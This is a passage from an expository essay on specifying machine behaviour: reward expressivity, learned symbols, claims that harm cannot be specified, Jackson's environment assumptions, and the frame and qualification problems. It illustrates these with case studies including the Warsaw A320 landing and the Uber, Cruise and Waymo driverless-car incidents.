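| no | no | yes | impossible | |
| yes | no | yes | impossible | |
| yes | yes | no | impossible | |

The cell test explains the first two exclusions. The robot computes its information state from its actions and readings, so two histories with the same actions and readings also have the same information state.

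The last exclusion seems to be a mistake. A counterexample is the corridor bent into a ring of ten places, again without sensors, where the task is to move right on the first step. States can express this task, because the robot's second place must be one further round the ring than its first, and actions can express it as "R first". Information states can't, because the robot could be anywhere at the start and after each move, so its information state is the same whatever it does. The paper only sketches a proof, which combines the states of one history with the actions of another and assumes that the result could happen, but on the ring it couldn't. By the cell test, then, five of the combinations can occur and two can't.

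### When the form of the instruction is too weak

Passing the cell test is necessary for writing the instruction, but it isn't sufficient. For example, temporal logic has no formula that requires an even number of moves before the first stop, although a list of the moves is enough to check whether the robot complied.

Numerical objectives have a limit of this kind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. These *Markov* rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying to increase its total reward. One way to define a task is as a set of acceptable *policies*, which are fixed rules that assign an action to every state. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same total and every other policy earns less.

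Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no such reward exists. In their simplest example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but it can be any of the four.

A household version shows why. A robot serves two guests in turn and should give one of them tea and the other coffee, either way round. The state records only which guest the robot is facing. Whatever rewards the designer chooses, the totals $V$ satisfy

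$$V(\text{tea},\text{coffee}) + V(\text{coffee},\text{tea}) = V(\text{tea},\text{tea}) + V(\text{coffee},\text{coffee})$$

because each side adds up the same four rewards. If both policies on the left earn the highest possible total $m$, the right side must also come to $2m$. Neither policy there can earn more than $m$, so both earn exactly $m$, and the robot has no reason to avoid serving two teas. Relaxing the demand, so that the good policies only have to beat the bad ones, doesn't help, since the left side would then be larger than the right.

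The vocabulary in this example is rich enough to state the task, because a record of who got which drink separates success from failure. A formula in temporal logic can use that record, but a sum of rewards that each depend on one guest can't. The designer can fix the objective by adding the first guest's drink to the state and rewarding the robot for serving something different next. The theorem therefore limits what a reward can express with a given description of the state, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates it in those terms.

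Another fix is to keep several scores. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some collection of Markov rewards can always characterize a given set of policies. For the two guests, one score could count teas and another coffees, and each would have to reach one.

The original paper also gives an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, determines whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. The algorithm expresses the requirement that good policies beat bad ones as linear inequalities in the rewards and checks whether they have a solution. It needs the environment as input, though. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters to a manufacturer that wants to use the same objective for robots in many different kitchens.

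They also tried random tasks in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may be stranger than the ones people set, so these results don't show how often a household would run into the problem.

### Deriving the symbols from the skills

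In the cup example, somebody had to think of "full". Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) showed in *From Skills to Symbols* that a robot can derive the symbols it needs for one purpose, judging whether it can carry out a plan.

They assume that the robot already has a fixed set of skills, such as opening a door or picking up a bottle. Each skill $o$ has a set of states from which it can start, here written $\mathrm{Start}(o)$. If the robot is somewhere in a set of states $Z$, then $\mathrm{Im}(Z,o)$ is the set of states in which it might be after using the skill. A plan that uses $o_1$ and then $o_2$ is certain to be executable exactly when

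$$Z \subseteq \mathrm{Start}(o_1) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Im}(Z,o_1) \subseteq \mathrm{Start}(o_2)$$

Longer plans repeat the second check for each further step. A vocabulary is therefore sufficient for judging any plan if it can be used to name each skill's starting set and work out the result of using that skill. Such a vocabulary is also necessary, since any correct test has to agree with these conditions. Distinctions that never affect either check can be left out, however important they look to a person.

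Real robots can't learn the boundaries of these sets exactly. In a simulated playroom, a tiny error in one learned boundary could make a workable plan appear impossible. The researchers therefore extended the theorem to probabilities, so the robot can calculate how likely a plan is to be executable.

They tested this version on a two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The engineers supplied skills for driving to each container, opening and closing them, working a light switch, and picking up and putting down the bottle. The robot used these skills 167 times and, from depth images, map positions and joint angles, learned symbols that a person might call "at the cupboard" or "cooler open". It learned no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard. The bottle could only be in the cooler, in the gripper or in the cupboard, so symbols for the first two were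 enough.

Using these symbols, the robot found each of two test plans in about five milliseconds. The cupboard light blinded the camera, and the open cupboard door blocked the switch, so the robot turned off the light before it opened the door. It opened both containers before it picked up the bottle, because it couldn't open anything while holding it. Compressing the images introduced an error into the learned symbols, which gave driving to the cupboard a 4% chance of flipping the light switch.

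This strongly supports the view that a description only needs to be good enough for its purpose, since here the purpose determines the description. But the purpose is narrow. If the gripper can lift full and empty cups equally well, the difference affects none of the checks, and the derived vocabulary may have no word for "full". The robot could then spill tea on the carpet while following a plan that is correct in its own vocabulary. Konidaris and colleagues do allow for goals, by treating each goal as an extra skill that can start only in the goal states, and their probabilistic version also predicts rewards. But a person still has to supply the goal or the reward, and may leave out something they want. With the simplest kind of skill, which always ends in the same small set of states, the robot can plan only for goals that include every state in one of those sets.

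The vocabulary also depends on the robot's skills. A robot that drives to the middle of each wall needs symbols such as "at the left wall", while one that follows walls to the corners needs symbols for corners, even in the same room. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, accepts that new skills require a new set of symbols and proposes using each set to learn further skills, then repeating the process. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) instead learns symbols from demonstrations first and then uses them to learn the skills. Demonstrations might introduce distinctions that matter to people, if the demonstrators act on them.

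### Is "harm" impossible to specify?

Some sceptics think that for certain words no vocabulary will ever be rich enough. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove this for harm, using information theory. The claim is

$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

$O$ is the true verdict on whether a case is harmful, and the $I$ inside the brackets is the information in the specification. $H(O)$, the *entropy*, measures in bits how uncertain someone is about the verdict before knowing anything about the case. $I(O;I)$, the *mutual information*, measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The inequality means the specification always leaves some uncertainty about the verdict.

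We can check this with the cups. Suppose the verdict is whether a randomly chosen cup will spill if the robot moves it. Since 15 of the 100 will spill, $H(O)$ is about 0.61 bits. Knowing whether the cup is open or lidded removes about 0.12 bits of this uncertainty, or a fifth. Young calls this fraction the safety-capability ratio. If the specification also includes the predicate "full", it removes all 0.61 bits and the ratio is 1, which the theorem rules out.

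The theorem avoids this counterexample only by assuming that the truth about harm is "external" to the specification. In a proof sketch, Young argues that an external truth contains information the specification lacks, whereas a perfect specification would fully determine the truth. These claims contradict each other, but the first already assumes that the specification is incomplete. If "external" means only that the facts about harm don't depend on what somebody wrote down, the cups satisfy the assumption and the conclusion is false. The proof also fails in the trivial case where nothing in the robot's surroundings can be harmful, since both sides are then zero.

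Information theory establishes that the two quantities are equal exactly when the specification determines the verdict in every case that has some chance of occurring. This is the cell condition in different notation. To find out whether a particular vocabulary meets it for a particular kind of harm, people have to examine that vocabulary and that harm.

Young also offers three conjectures with supporting arguments. They rely on *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the meanings people attach to a word are spread. The first is that no formal system can guarantee agreement with the truth when a word has more than one meaning. Young infers $I(O;I) < H(O)$ from $H(O) > 0$, but the example of the cups shows that this doesn't follow. The second is that an agent can't fully trust its own criteria for such words. Young argues this by analogy with Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what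 formal systems can prove about their own proofs. The third is that no finite amount of learning yields a complete account of such a word. Learning from finite data usually leaves some uncertainty, but this doesn't prove that the uncertainty will matter. Young acknowledges that the assumptions about formal systems and external truth are open to challenge.

Young's medical example is a better argument. Doctors must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. People who know every fact about the case can still disagree about which choice does less harm. More predicates about the patients wouldn't help, because the disagreement is about values. A specification could give a definite verdict by fixing whose judgment counts, but some people would reject that choice of judge. This is a real limit on specifying harm, but it has little bearing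 on cases where people don't disagree about values, such as a full cup of tea over a carpet.

Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes a similar claim by a different route, arguing that the rules for acting safely in the real world contain more information than any feasible neural network can store. The proof sketch assumes that these rules, like laws and taboos, are mostly independent and arbitrary, and therefore can't be compressed. That may be true of some taboos, but a general rule such as "don't carry full open cups" covers many cases. Yao also calculates that if only one rule is safe, it is a tiny share of all possible rules, such as 1 in 256 when there are three yes-or-no predicates. People don't choose rules at random, so this small share is little cause for alarm.

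*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the narrower claim that the trouble comes from *closed* specifications, which stay fixed once written. It leaves open whether specifications that can change would escape Yao's results on how hard it is to verify that a system is safe. The narrower claim fits the cup example much better. The words "open", "lidded" and "full" were enough for the first party, and they failed at the second only if nobody could tell the robot about loose lids.

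## How can a machine follow its program and still cause an accident?

Moving only the lidded cups would have spilled tea at the second party, because the rule relied on a claim about lids that was no longer true.

Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) gives such claims a specific role in the design of a computer system. Its main example is a lift.

### What a lift controller can touch

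Jackson separates the machine, which is the computer and its program, from the environment, the part of the world where people will see and judge the results. Requirements concern the environment. People who order a lift want the car to come when someone presses the button, and they can ask for this without mentioning a computer.

The machine affects the environment only through *shared phenomena*, which are events and states that belong to both. When a lift's controller turns on the motor, that event belongs to both the machine and the environment, though the programmer and the motor's manufacturer probably call it different things. Similarly, a sensor in the shaft at floor 2 shares its state with a bit in the computer's memory. The machine controls the motor event, and the environment controls the sensor. The machine cannot directly sense or control anything else, such as the position of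 the lift car or a passenger who gives up waiting and leaves.

The controller therefore has to bring the car to a floor using only a motor switch and some sensors. It can do this because the environment behaves in regular ways. Jackson lists four:

- When the motor starts in the upward direction, the car begins to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The shaft lets the car move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
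- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor stops, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

The program can then be very simple. It starts the motor upward, waits for the sensor to come on, and stops the motor. At that moment the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and it coasts up another 8 inches. It stops a quarter of an inch too low, which few passengers will notice.

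Jackson writes the general pattern as

$$E, S \vdash R$$

Here $E$ is the set of environment assumptions, $S$ the specification and $R$ the requirement. All three consist of statements here, although $R$ and $S$ stood for sets of states earlier. The sign $\vdash$ means that $R$ can be deduced from $E$ and $S$ without further knowledge of the environment. In the lift example, $E$ contains the four regularities, $S$ describes the three steps of the program, and $R$ requires the car to stop within half an inch of floor level.

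Suppose a worn brake lets the car coast for 12 inches. The program runs exactly as before, but the car halts 3.75 inches above the floor and somebody may trip, so $S$ is true and $R$ is false. If the deduction is valid, this can happen only when an assumption in $E$ is false. But a false assumption doesn't always cause trouble. If the car coasts for 8.1 inches, the fourth regularity is strictly false and the car still stops within the tolerance.

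Jackson requires the specification to mention only shared phenomena, so that programmers can satisfy it without knowing anything about lifts. This division of labour is useful, but it means that a programmer who checks the program against $S$, however carefully, will never discover the worn brake. Smith made much the same complaint about correctness proofs, and the formula shows where to look for what such proofs miss.

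The worn brake is a fairly easy problem, because the sensor goes off again when the car rises too far, and a better program could use this signal to bring the car back. Some requirements, however, are impossible for any program to meet. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. An ordinary lift can't detect who pressed a button or who got out, so the controller can receive identical signals on two journeys even though it should stop at the floor on one and skip it on the other. By the cell test, the vocabulary of shared phenomena is too poor, and the customer would have to change the lift itself, perhaps by giving each passenger a card to scan.

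### Exceptions without end

Engineers can rely on the formula only if $E$ is true, and Jackson doubts that anyone can be sure of this for the physical world. He writes that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases. For example, "When the motor starts, the car rises" is false if the cable has snapped, the car is overloaded, or someone has jammed a suitcase in the door.

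He treats shared phenomena differently because engineers have built them to be unambiguous. A keyboard's circuits, for example, leave no doubt about whether somebody pressed a key, whereas witnesses may disagree about whether one car hit another.

Jackson wants engineers to choose a small number of basic terms and write a *designation* for each, an informal rule for recognizing the thing in the world. "Mother" is a poor basic term because it might include stepmothers. "Genetic mother" is better, although genetic engineering could one day make even that unclear. The rule only has to work well enough where and when people will use the system. "$b$ is a bird" is good enough for a system at a children's zoo, but not for one that studies evolution.

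Jackson therefore sides with those who think a description need only be adequate for its purpose, though he agrees with Smith that every description is imperfect. He also accepts that engineers' claims about a finished system can't be more accurate than their rules for recognizing things.

Jackson illustrates the danger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. An indicator on the control panel was supposed to show whether a certain valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. During the accident, it indicated "shut" when the valve was open. Jackson thinks the lack of a clear designation for "valve shut" made this mistake easy. A robot that reports success when its arm reaches the right position can be wrong in a similar way, because the gripper may be empty.

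A measurement that stands in for something a machine can't sense can work for months and then fail because of something that seems unrelated. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes a car that should release its handbrake when the driver wants to leave. The computer can't sense what the driver wants, so it relies on engine speed. The designers assume that drivers who want to leave press the accelerator, and that engine speed rises only when someone presses it. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up with nobody touching the pedal, and the computer releases the handbrake.

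Van Lamsweerde finds this fault on paper by supposing each assumption is false and asking what could make it false. He also distinguishes facts about physical things from what he calls expectations, such as "the driver will press the accelerator". The machine can't enforce an expectation, so the people involved may need instructions.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with 64 passengers and six crew. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

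An airliner has three main ways to slow down after it lands. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, and brakes act on the wheels. Full spoilers or reverse thrust could cause a crash in the air, so the computers must allow them on the ground and block them in flight. The designers had to define "on the ground" using readings from the landing gear, because the computers had no direct reading of it. The official Polish report gives the conditions they chose.

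| Device | When the computers allowed it |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear struts compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both main gears turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | The wheels on both main gears turning at more than 80% of a computed reference speed |

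For the spoilers, $R$ is that they work whenever the plane is on the runway and the pilots have selected them. $S$ is the first row of the table. To get from $S$ to $R$, the designers needed an assumption in $E$:

$$\text{on the runway} \;\Rightarrow\; (\text{both struts compressed}) \;\lor\; (\text{both sets of wheels above 72 knots})$$

That evening the assumption was false for nine seconds. The pilots had heard reports of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they were flying faster than usual. They also tilted the plane to the right against a crosswind. The right main gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and about four seconds later the pilots moved the reverser levers to full. The left gear came down nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The plane left the 2,800-metre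 runway at 72 knots and hit the bank 90 metres further on.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) calculated why the struts took so long to compress. When the nose wheel touched, the plane was moving through the air at 149 knots, and its wings still carried 49.5 of its 58.8 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both main struts required at least 12.6 tonnes. Leyman therefore estimates that even a perfectly level landing would have meant a delay of about four seconds.

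The wheel-speed condition could have unlocked the spoilers anyway, but the tyres aquaplaned, sliding without grip over about three millimetres of water on the runway. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers may have assumed, without stating it, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.

The specification required only one of the two conditions to be met, but at Warsaw both failed for the same reason. The high speed produced more lift, which kept weight off the struts, and tyres that carry little weight slide more easily on water. A designer who treated the two conditions as independent would have overestimated the protection they gave.

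The official report on the Warsaw accident found the aircraft serviceable, and the computers did what their specification required. The crew had no way to override the lock. At Thule, officers could overrule the warning computers because they knew something that wasn't in the program. The Warsaw pilots had only seconds, and the report concludes that the first touch gave them the false impression that both landing gears were on the runway.

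It was also hard to write a designation for "on the ground". For several seconds, the plane had one main gear on the runway while its wings carried most of its weight. A looser condition would have let the brakes work sooner, but it might also have raised the spoilers on a plane that had only bounced. Airbus used a looser condition on the larger A330 and A340. According to Leyman, it required only one main gear and the nose gear to be on the ground.

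### How much did the braking logic matter?

The official report attributes the accident to the crew's decisions and actions after they heard about the windshear, which were affected by the design of the braking system and the lack of information in the manual about longer landing distances. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the controllers' wind readings were delayed. Three of the main wheels had badly worn tyres. According to the report, the pilots could still have broken off the landing and flown round again.

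Leyman built a numerical model of the landing to measure how much each factor mattered. In the actual conditions, the plane needed more than 3,100 metres to stop and had about 2,830 metres of runway. The A330's braking logic would have reduced the stopping distance to 2,745 metres. (Leyman's discussion gives 2,510, but in his table that lower figure also assumes no aquaplaning.) Without aquaplaning, the wheels would have spun up at once and the plane would have stopped in about 2,350 metres. If the crew had stayed within the airline's limits for speed and tailwind, the plane would have needed about 2,225 metres. Any one of these changes could have kept the plane on the runway, so Leyman sees little point in naming a single cause.

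His figures also show how an assumption about the environment can become less safe even when the software stays the same. He calculates that the braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots if they expected windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left a margin of 3 in gusty weather. On the day, the plane came over the runway about 29 knots too fast.

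Höhl and Ladkin (1997) applied a stricter test of causation, from the philosopher David Lewis, to the official report. For each pair of events or conditions, they asked whether the second would still have happened without the first, with everything else kept as similar as possible. They found two causes that the official report mentions but leaves out of its conclusions: the earth bank, which the airport authority had built for radio equipment, and the runway surface.

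The collision with the bank killed the pilot and knocked out the passenger, whom nobody noticed as smoke filled the cabin. Höhl and Ladkin accept that the plane might have broken up and burned anyway, but they think that with a clear area beyond the runway, the landing might have been an incident rather than an accident. The report didn't list the bank as a cause, so it didn't recommend moving the bank. Höhl and Ladkin point out that the Polish authorities were responsible for the bank, the runway and the report, but they draw no conclusion from this.

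Their criticism seems right, and it also applies to the many commentators who explained the Warsaw accident purely in terms of software. The false assumption explains why the brakes came on late but not, by itself, why two people died, because designers can also protect people when an assumption turns out to be false, for example with a longer runway or open ground beyond it.

### Driverless cars

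A driverless car has a harder task than the A320's braking computer, because trained networks must first sort its camera, radar and laser readings into cars, cyclists, pedestrians and other things. When the car hurts someone, the software may have lacked a rule, the perception system may have misread the scene, or the company may have put the car on the road without proper precautions. Official investigations often find more than one of these failures.

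On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car's design had no rule for pedestrians who cross outside crossings. In Jackson's terms, $E$ contained the assumption that pedestrians use crossings, which is false in every city.

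The software also misclassified Herzberg, first as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and switched labels several times. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to detect that she was walking steadily across the road. A rule about pedestrians outside crossings wouldn't have been enough, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. A rule to slow down for any solid object that might enter the car's path would have depended less on the label.

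The engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms. They relied on a human operator to step in, which was an expectation in Van Lamsweerde's sense, but nobody made sure that it held. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB called her distraction the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators, among the contributing factors. Jackson had warned that $E$ must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in use, because people's habits change. Someone in a car that nearly always drives itself well is likely to stop watching the road.

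In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it clears the road, but it relies on the assumption that nobody is under the car.

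Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. Its recall notice described the fault as pulling over in some situations where the car should have stayed where it was. Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had lost track of the woman. Even without better cameras, a simple rule could have made these perception errors harmless: the car must not move if a person was just in front of it and the software no longer knows where she is.

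Cruise's management failure came mostly after the accident. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that omitted the dragging. The omission didn't cause the woman's injuries, but regulators can't stop other cars from repeating a fault they don't know about.

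Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had trouble with the basic American rule that drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. Waymo said that the bus had been partly blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's angle.

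The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases during the autumn, including several after Waymo had updated its software. An awkward angle wouldn't explain them all. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. By January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation, the district had counted more than 20 cases, none of which had injured anyone.

The rule about stopping for school buses was already in the law and well known, but the cars needed a reliable way to turn it into conditions on their sensor readings. Even this rule has exceptions. In Texas, for instance, oncoming drivers needn't stop if a physical barrier divides the road, but they must stop if only a turning lane separates them from the bus. People outside the company can't easily tell how often the cars missed the stop arm and how often they detected it and drove on.

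The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined. A narrower operational design domain (the stated conditions under which an automated system is meant to work) would have prevented most of the violations even before anyone understood their cause.

### Are flawed requirements nearly always to blame?

Leveson, a safety engineer, blames unsafe requirements for virtually all accidents involving software. Her definition of requirements includes the specifications that programmers receive. She has looked at hundreds of such accidents over about forty years, and she writes that none of them involved programmers making a mistake in implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe.

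Leveson argues that software can't hurt anyone by itself, so whether it is safe depends on what it controls. Guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it there. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients fatal overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Much of its software came from the Therac-20, where the same flaws had been harmless because the hardware was different.

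Spacecraft software provides some evidence for her view. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 87 safety-related software errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, and found that they most often came from the requirements. But engineers caught these errors in testing, so they may differ from the errors that get past the tests and cause accidents.

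NASA's Prokop classified 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. In 40% of the incidents, code was missing because nobody had foreseen the situation or written a requirement for it. One was the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the landing engine too early after falsely detecting a landing. The error was the opposite of the one at Warsaw, where the computers failed to detect a landing that had already begun.

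Only 16% of the incidents were ordinary programming errors. This supports the view that missing requirements are a bigger problem than coding mistakes, but coding mistakes still matter. Prokop counts the Ariane 5 and Therac-25 accidents as programming errors, though Leveson uses both to make her case. Jackson also calls the Therac-25 failures relatively straightforward programming errors. Prokop and Leveson disagree partly because Prokop classified how the software misbehaved and deliberately set aside why it was written that way, while Leveson asks what allowed a bug to become lethal.

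Leveson's claim also depends on the word "complete". If Jackson is right that general statements about the world may have unlimited exceptions, requirements for a machine that acts in the world may never be complete. Then no accident could count as a programmer's failure to carry out complete requirements, and the claim would be true whatever the accident reports contained. The claim is much stronger as advice about where to look first. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, came to a similar view in 1996. He said that failures had nearly always come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management, and that the world did not suffer much from the problem his field had set out to solve.

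Leveson's claim is harder to apply to trained networks. Uber's requirements were clearly flawed because they didn't allow for pedestrians away from crossings. But the network also mislabeled a woman with a bicycle, which the engineers surely wanted it to recognize and had failed to train it to do. Leveson could reply that the requirements for the whole car should have covered objects the network couldn't identify. That is reasonable, but it again treats the network's failure to meet one requirement as a missing requirement for the car.

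Prokop raises a related doubt about blaming requirements in hindsight. F-22 fighters had a software failure at the international date line in 2007, on their first overseas deployment. Somebody could have required all calculations to allow for crossing that line. Prokop asks whether anyone should have been expected to think of it, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the error.

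## Can the missing conditions be written in one by one?

A single sentence in the F-22's requirements would have covered the date line, and most omissions found after an accident are just as easy to fix. Researchers in logic-based AI tried to write a complete list in advance. In the late 1950s John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed giving machines common sense as logical statements from which a program could deduce what to do. He and his colleagues found that describing even one simple action takes a surprising number of these statements.

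### Three problems in one boat trip

Suppose a robot has to row a picnic basket across a river. An engineer begins with the rule that if the boat is at the near bank and the robot rows across, the boat will be at the far bank.

This rule doesn't determine whether the lid of the basket is still shut on arrival. In ordinary logic, a statement has no consequences for things it doesn't mention. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged, which they called the *frame problem*. The obvious remedy is to write a separate statement for each thing that each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 50 predicates, if each action changes three predicates, the engineer needs 60 statements about what changes and 940 about what stays the same.

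The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions. Rowing moves the boat, but also the basket and the sandwiches. The engineer can cover everything on board with a general law that whatever is in the boat is where the boat is. But if the robot also assumes that things mostly stay as they were, the law allows two results. Either the basket crossed the river, or it stayed at the near bank and is no longer in the boat. Each result changes one fact about the basket, so the assumption doesn't favor either. The law leaves out the fact that the boat carries the basket along. In the 1990s, logicians such as Fangzhen Lin dealt with this by adding explicit statements about what causes what.

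McCarthy used a rowboat to illustrate the *qualification problem*, which concerns everything that could prevent an action from succeeding. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. People can still think of another requirement after any such list. For example, the boat must not leak or be chained to the jetty, and the river must not be frozen.

McCarthy also imagined giving someone the puzzle about missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river in a small boat. The solver suggests walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't exclude one, and then proposes a helicopter. When told the official solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Most people know to assume the boat is usable unless something indicates otherwise, and McCarthy wanted to give machines the same convention. It would also resolve much of the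 trouble over Smith's refrigerator contract.

### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

In 1980 McCarthy published a method called *circumscription*. In the form he later gave it, the engineer writes rules with a built-in exception:

$$\mathrm{Boat}(x) \land \neg\mathrm{Ab}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{CanCross}(x)$$

Here $\mathrm{Ab}(x)$ means that $x$ is abnormal, so the rule is that any boat that isn't abnormal can cross. Other rules give particular abnormalities, such as a missing oar. Circumscription then adds the assumption that as few things are abnormal as the written statements allow. If $A(\mathrm{Ab}, Z)$ stands for all those statements, and $Z$ for the predicates that may adjust to fit, such as $\mathrm{CanCross}$, the result is

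$$A(\mathrm{Ab}, Z) \land \neg\exists p, z\,\bigl[A(p,z) \land p < \mathrm{Ab}\bigr]$$

The expression $p < \mathrm{Ab}$ means that $p$ is true only of things that $\mathrm{Ab}$ is true of, but not of all of them. In words, all the statements are true, and they could not all be true if only some of the abnormal things were abnormal.

A robot with a boat and two oars can now conclude that the boat will cross, without first ruling out sea monsters. If it then learns that an oar is missing, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact never removes a conclusion that already followed.

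But suppose the robot's camera detects a hole in the hull, and nobody has written that a hole makes a boat abnormal. The smallest set of abnormal boats is still empty, so the robot rows out and sinks. The default lets it act without a full list of exceptions, but it can recognize only the exceptions somebody listed. The program that looked for a warehouse controller failed because nobody had ruled out moving walls. A circumscribing robot makes the opposite mistake by treating whatever the writer forgot as harmless.

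How much this matters depends on how common the forgotten exceptions are and how often the robot acts. If they ruin one trip in 1,000, a family with a rowboat may never notice, but a company whose robots make 1,000 trips a day will lose a boat a day on average.

### The gun that unloaded itself

McCarthy hoped that circumscription would also solve the frame problem. The engineer would count every change as an abnormality, and circumscription would keep the number of abnormalities to a minimum. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University published an example where this fails: someone loads a gun, waits a moment and fires it at Fred.

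Everyone expects Fred to die, an outcome with one abnormal change, from alive to dead. But in another outcome, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. This also contains one abnormal change, and neither outcome's set of abnormalities is part of the other's, so the logic doesn't favor the first. It implies only that either Fred dies or the gun becomes unloaded. Similarly, a robot that puts the oars in the rowlocks, waits and rows can't conclude that the boat will move, because the oars might have vanished during the wait.

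The *Yale shooting problem* led to years of attempts to repair the logic. One was to prefer outcomes in which changes happen as late as possible, so the gun stays loaded until someone fires it. The computer scientist Henry Kautz described a case where this goes wrong: a driver parks a car, comes back hours later and finds it gone. Under the repaired logic, the thief must have taken it just before the driver returned.

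Raymond Reiter's solution, published in 1991, avoids counting abnormalities. For each predicate $F$, the engineer writes one *successor state axiom*, which covers every action $a$:

$$F(\text{after } a) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a) \lor \bigl(F(\text{before } a) \land \neg\gamma_F^{-}(a)\bigr)$$

The condition $\gamma_F^{+}(a)$ holds if $a$ makes $F$ true, and $\gamma_F^{-}(a)$ holds if $a$ makes it false. So the boat is at the far bank if the robot has just rowed it there, or if it was there already and the robot hasn't just rowed it back. The gun stops being loaded only when somebody unloads or fires it, so it stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred. The engineer with 50 predicates and 20 actions needs 50 of these axioms, 20 more to specify when each action is possible, and some bookkeeping, instead of 1,000 statements.

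Reiter qualified his solution with the word "sometimes" in the title. His axioms save an enormous amount of writing about what doesn't change, but the engineer must know every way each predicate can change and must already have worked any indirect effects into the axioms. In the basic version, each action has a definite result and only the listed actions occur. If the current can carry off an untied boat and nobody included the current, the robot will deduce that the boat is still where the robot left it.

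Within those conditions the solution works well, and Murray Shanahan, author of a book on the frame problem, regards the narrow logical version of the problem as largely solved. A related idea has been very successful in software. *Separation logic*, a method for checking programs, includes a rule that if a piece of code uses only certain memory locations, anything true of the other locations stays true after the code runs. Engineers have applied tools based on it to programs with tens of millions of lines. The method can also check that the code uses only those locations, but a robot has no such guarantee about a physical effect like a boat's wake, which isn't confined to a set area.

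### Which facts matter?

A robot could have perfect axioms and still fail to consider a consequence that matters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come along.

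A robot's designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. A bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling a wagon out of the room won't change the colour of the walls. Their last model can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore. Successor state axioms would remove the need for proofs about the walls, but they wouldn't make any of these robots consider the bomb.

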